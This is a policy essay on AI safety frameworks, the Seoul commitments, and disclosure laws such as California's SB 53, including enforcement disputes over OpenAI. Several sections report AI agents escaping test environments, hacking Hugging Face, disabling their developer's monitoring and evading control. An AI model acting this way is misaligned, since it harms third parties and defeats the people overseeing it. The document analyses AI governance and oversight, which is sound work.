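Companies can stop publishing information that they disclose voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, gives some idea of how often they do. It scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they publish about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the risks.

The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average of about 41, although IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

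Companies' openness changed less than their average scores did. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 companies sent them reports, which would have raised the scores even if the companies had become no more open in general. The researchers designed new indicators for 2025, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. The mix of companies also changed.

Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven prepared reports, so they wrote six more themselves. The companies that declined may still publish a lot elsewhere, but at least some of the earlier cooperation seems to have depended on goodwill that didn't last.

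IBM's score shows why such rankings call for caution. IBM signed the Seoul commitments but never published the framework it had promised. A company can be very open about how it built a model while promising little about what it would do if a model proved dangerous.

### Whether delisting would have helped

The UN Global Compact delists companies about five months after they miss a reporting deadline. If the Seoul commitments had worked the same way, the list of signatories would have shrunk from 20 companies to 12 in July 2025. The case for such a rule is that it costs almost nothing and would have taken free publicity away from companies that did nothing to earn it. An advance warning might also have prompted one or two of them to publish. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations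 with regulators.

The UK government keeps the list of signatories, so it would have had to remove the companies that did not publish a safety framework, and that could have been awkward. One of them, Mistral, is French, and France was hosting the summit at which the frameworks were due. Others were from China and the United Arab Emirates, and persuading them to sign had taken some diplomacy. A non-profit such as METR would have had more freedom, but it can't remove a company from a government's list.

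Delisting is less useful for identifying silent companies when a pledge has few signatories. The Global Compact has thousands of members, most of them obscure, and without an official list nobody would notice which ones had stopped reporting. Anyone can check 20 AI developers in an afternoon. METR and the Midas Project checked them without official help, but most of the companies that had published nothing still didn't publish anything. An official removal might have attracted more attention, as it did when the Science Based Targets initiative marked the lapsed commitments of Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart.

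A delisted developer would probably have lost little. No major customer is known to insist that its AI supplier sign the Seoul commitments, and developers don't need to sign to release a model. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and still became leading developers. Several signatories are privately owned, so they have no share price to fall. Delisting would also have freed a company from its promise, whereas critics can point out that Mistral has broken its word as long as it remains on the list.

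The rule would also have missed the most important companies, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks. xAI could have released Grok 4 without publishing its test results and stayed on the list. A company whose framework scored 8% could have stayed on it too. The Global Compact has the same weakness, which matters more in AI because a handful of companies build most of the most powerful models.

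Someone could instead have checked what the frameworks contained before adding a company to the list or keeping it there, roughly as the regulator behind the UK Stewardship Code does with investors. The small number of signatories would have helped, since the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed came to just over 100 pages, which a few experts could read in a week. This check would have kept out the companies that signed three days before the deadline with no framework to show. It might also have led some companies with weaker frameworks to improve them or to leave. Checking whether companies then followed their frameworks would take much longer and require access to their internal records.

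### What lawmakers took from the pledges

Supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them partly as a way to establish what lawmakers could later require, and never claimed that promises would be enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to follow. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

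The European code of practice and California's SB 53 seem to have roughly followed what companies were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit. Signatories of the European code later committed to write a similar document and give it to the EU's AI Office, and SB 53 required the largest developers to publish and follow one. METR's comparison of passages from the European code and SB 53 with the companies' own documents shows clear overlap. For example, companies had written about capability thresholds, and the European code includes risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities.

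The pledges may have made such laws easier to pass. A company that already has a framework can't easily claim that writing one is impossible, and it spends less to comply with the law than a competitor without one. The 2026 accord could lead to laws in the same way. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

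But lawmakers might have required AI developers to write risk plans even without the pledges, since other dangerous industries already have to. They might even have done so sooner, because governments that could point to signed promises may have felt less need to act. King and Lenox warned that a code can work as a smoke screen in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, with no common legal minimum, a few motivated companies had adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic ones.

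A law that builds on companies' own documents can reproduce their faults. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause, a legal duty to follow the framework doesn't oblige it to pause. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a framework much more readily than any minimum standard for its contents.

The frameworks do at least show what a stricter law could require. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion. A government could therefore require much more than the typical framework contains while limiting itself to provisions that at least one developer has already promised.

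## AI developers' safety frameworks under disclosure laws

California's SB 53 has changed what AI developers publish, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed their practices. It requires the largest developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, but lets them choose and rewrite those promises. The clearest change in practice during 2026 was a pause in OpenAI's work on a new model, which is better explained by a security incident than by the law. But the law has made it easier to hold companies to their commitments. In February and again in September, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI says it has complied.

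### What SB 53 requires

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to anyone who trains or starts to train a "frontier" model, defined as one that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties, and the fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules, apply only to large developers, whose revenue, counting affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must still report serious incidents, for example, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

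A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for "catastrophic" risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
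- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. It also requires a company to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risks, but sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

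Suppose one developer writes that it will test every model for 30 days before release, and another writes that it will test for as long as it considers appropriate. If both test for ten days, only the first has broken its framework.

The law also creates several reporting duties, and the public sees only some of the results.

| What a large developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
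| Its safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| A materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
| Summaries of a new model's risk assessments and their results | By the model's release | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
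| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

A company can black out parts of the public documents to protect trade secrets or security if it describes what it removed and why. Reports to the emergency office are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies.

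The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, unless the case fits another part of the definition. Losing control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception to this harm requirement covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

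No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still face a fine for breaking it.

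Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test for a month might have committed one violation or 30.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, starting in 2028. Judging by the pollution audits in Gujarat, the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

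The EU can impose much larger fines. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice give their safety frameworks to its AI Office but generally don't have to publish them in full. The EU therefore relies mainly on a regulator to read the frameworks, while California also relies on journalists and campaigners.

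### Separate frameworks for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI both had voluntary frameworks before SB 53, and both have since written separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and describes the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular regulations.

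A company can have a legitimate reason to keep a voluntary document separate from its safety framework. If the state can fine the company for breaking any commitment in the framework, its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer commitments, much as American companies had a reason to loosen their ethics codes once they had to disclose waivers. A separate document lets the company keep making ambitious promises without that pressure, but the state may be unable to enforce the most ambitious ones.

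Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It published its reasons anyway, so keeping the policy separate from the legal framework made little difference in this case. The freedom to revise mattered much more. Anthropic could lawfully drop the promise under either arrangement, because the law lets a company revise its framework and doesn't require the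 justification to be a good one.

The split would matter more if a company broke a promise it had not withdrawn. For example, it might commit to 30 days of testing in its voluntary policy and to "appropriate" testing in its legal framework, then test for ten days. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework under SB 53, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the document's title. The company would probably reply that the law requires one framework, which it has published and followed.

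The rule against misleading statements gives the state another option, because it covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company told the public it was testing for 30 days when it knew it wasn't, the state could act no matter which document contained the promise. It would be harder to show that a promise about future conduct was misleading when the company made it.

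A separate legal framework can also contain promises that the voluntary one lacks. OpenAI's newer document covers the four kinds of risk that the EU's code of practice singles out: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that the Midas Project, the watchdog behind both accusations, says OpenAI's voluntary framework includes no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI seems to have made an extra commitment in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators, and the Midas Project then accused it of not keeping that commitment.

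### The accusations against OpenAI

The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

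OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

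OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. It told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. It also clarified its rule in the same report that applied it to a new product. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the original wording ambiguous. But the Midas Project couldn't show that the model had long-range autonomy. It argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international tests of how well models complete tasks by themselves, which is suggestive but indirect evidence.

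If the state had to decide this case, the outcome would depend largely on whose reading of an unclear promise prevailed. A company that can choose among plausible readings after building a model has a much weaker duty than its framework appears to impose. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The September accusation is easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assigning each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for any of the three. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in the year.

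OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its published safety reports, where it assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. That framework partly overlaps with its legal framework. Astra, for instance, received the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of assessments carried out under its legal framework. OpenAI should therefore have published some result by the time of release if it assessed these models for loss of control under that framework, and it may have broken the framework if it did not assess them.

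Both accusations come from a campaign group, and neither report describes a ruling by a regulator or court. The second accusation is considerably stronger because anyone can check a safety report for a tier, whereas the February dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence and on an ability that OpenAI admits it can't measure directly.

### Why OpenAI paused work on Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within days, outside experts asked whether OpenAI's own rules required it to stop developing the models involved.

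The "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also covers models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards and security controls.

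Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached that level, but he conceded OpenAI could dispute it. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws used in July were serious enough to qualify. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI didn't answer directly and said a review was under way.

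On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

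OpenAI had published the first version of its framework in 2023, and SB 53 had been in force since January, but neither had stopped OpenAI from running tests that its models could escape from. It paused some of the work less than a month after the incident, so the timing suggests that the incident was the main cause.

OpenAI's framework probably influenced its response. The framework included a category that OpenAI could put Astra in and a promise about what to do next, and critics could quote a specific sentence from it. Without it, OpenAI might have fixed the test environment and carried on. But the August pause was narrower than a plain reading of "halt further development" suggests, because work that met the new controls could continue. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those controls amounted to the safeguards the framework required.

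There is less reason to credit SB 53. The promise to halt was in OpenAI's voluntary framework, so it isn't clear that the state could have enforced it. OpenAI's lawyers may still have worried about the law, and outsiders wouldn't necessarily know. A better test would be whether a developer stops work when its model reaches the top threshold in ordinary testing, with no incident or press coverage. If only developers covered by a law did this, the law would deserve much more credit.

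### A gap in the reporting rules

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the July incident didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules. This is unsurprising, since the law's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or damage on an enormous scale. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. A disclosure law that doesn't cover an event like this gives the public little protection against companies less willing to disclose.

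In August OpenAI asked California to widen the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed that the law also cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get round a developer's internal security. Constantin reports that no other major AI developer had yet asked for changes to the law.

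This could be a sincere response to a frightening event. It would also impose on competitors some of the burdens that OpenAI was about to bear anyway. A definition based on breaking into other organisations would not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable its monitoring. Such a case might fall under SB 53's exception for deceptive models, if it showed a large enough increase in risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

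### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisances (activities that harm or endanger a whole community).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. OpenAI had given assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to Bonta, the company left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that it continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

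OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

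OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The claim about misleading statements resembles *Nike v. Kasky*, which involved the same unfair competition law but was settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were false. If the current claim goes to trial, a judge might have to compare what an AI developer said about its safety practices with its internal records. None of the published scores of safety frameworks is based on such a comparison.

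The unfair competition law also offers different remedies from SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But it is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order could change OpenAI's practice far more than a fine of any size could.

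### The maximum fine and the gain from an earlier launch

A $1 million fine is small for the companies that SB 53 covers. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

An invented developer shows how the sums might look. Assume that:

- it has yearly revenue of $10 billion
- its new model will raise revenue by 5%, and half of the extra money is profit
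- it promised four more weeks of testing, and can launch four weeks earlier by breaking that promise.

The extra revenue is $500 million a year, or about $38 million over four weeks, so the early launch earns the company about $19 million in profit. The table compares this profit with the maximum fine, first if the company is certain to pay it and then if it has a one-in-four chance of paying.

| Basis for the fine | Maximum fine | Average cost at one chance in four |
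|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| SB 53, one violation for each of 28 days | $28 million | $7 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $75 million |

If the state counts one violation, the company gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain to be fined. If the state counts each day as a separate violation, the fine deters the company only when it is very likely to be caught. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 6%. However, breaking a published framework isn't automatically a breach of the EU's rules, so the company might not face that fine.

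These figures depend entirely on the assumptions. A smaller developer, or one whose customers don't mind waiting a month, would gain less. The calculation also leaves out several costs that could easily be larger than the fine.

Litigation can come from people who have no power to enforce SB 53. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) adds that a coalition of states had demanded that OpenAI immediately stop the tests that led to the July incident until it could show that it could run them safely.

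In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. The non-profits may lack standing, since private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. But if a court order in any of these cases delayed the invented developer's next model by four weeks, the developer would lose its whole gain.

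Whistleblowers make companies more likely to get caught. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so others would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

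Suppose this raised the chance of a fine in the example from one in four to three in four. If the lapse counted as a single violation, the average cost would rise only to $750,000, too little to deter the company. If each day counted separately, the average cost would rise to $21 million, slightly more than the gain. Better detection therefore does little to deter lapses until the penalty for each one is large enough.

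Customers could matter more than either. If the developer lost customers who bring in 0.4% of its yearly revenue, and half of that revenue was profit, its profit would fall by $20 million. A bank or hospital might well leave a supplier that had lied about testing. But companies that quietly missed their 2020 emissions targets suffered no visible harm, so a developer may reasonably doubt that its customers will notice. Investors can also punish a company that misleads them, and that risk will grow for Anthropic if it sells shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in November.

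### Developers that the law does not cover

The obvious way to measure SB 53's effect would be to compare the developers it covers with similar ones it doesn't. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 are the best available group for this, but they don't make a good comparison.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the signatories SB 53 is most likely to cover. All five had at least a draft framework before it became law, so it can't be the reason they first wrote one. The law may also cover some other signatories with frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, depending on how much computing power they use to train their models. Outsiders often can't verify that amount. The law directs California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends updates to the definitions.

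The signatories that published nothing differ from the others in many ways besides their legal position. Most are based outside the United States, and several train much smaller models. A company can also have a framework that the public has never seen. Mistral had no published framework by METR's latest count, but it has signed the EU's code and so has to write one for the AI Office.

Comparing the contents of frameworks before and after January 2026 would be more useful. A researcher could score each framework on the same criteria and check whether covered developers' frameworks improved more than Cohere's or Naver's. However, the groups would be very small, and the EU's rules and the July incident affected some of the same companies in the same period. The change that outsiders have noticed most is also for the worse. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, four of the five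 developers most clearly covered by the law had weakened or dropped their promises to pause by July 2026.

The retreat shows that a duty to follow a framework didn't stop companies from removing the framework's most demanding promise. It doesn't show that SB 53 caused the removal. Competition between developers had become fierce, and Anthropic's new policy explicitly depends on the company's lead over its competitors.

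### Whether the law asks for too little

California's lawmakers argued that voluntary frameworks had already become good practice in the industry, but that some developers didn't report enough. They wanted to standardise reports without burdening smaller companies that trail the leaders. They also accepted that safety would depend partly on developers taking more care than the law required.

The September accusation is the best evidence for this approach. The Midas Project could point to missing risk tiers because OpenAI had published a document that promised them, and it could argue that their absence was illegal because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. Before 2026 it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise. Under California's supply chain law, policy disclosure worked best where campaigners were watching, and a few watchdogs can easily track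 a handful of AI developers.

Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, nevertheless thinks the law requires very little. He told Nolan that a company must adopt a safety plan of its own choice, be honest about it and follow it, but can change it as needed. A developer can comply by making weak promises, or by making strong ones and dropping them shortly before they would restrict what it does.

Requiring companies to give notice before weakening a framework would address part of this. If a company had to publish the change 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, employees, customers and lawmakers could object in time. This would not stop a determined company, but it would place almost no burden on careful ones. Requiring minimum thresholds and safeguards would go much further, but lawmakers would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, the question developers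 have answered worst in their own frameworks.
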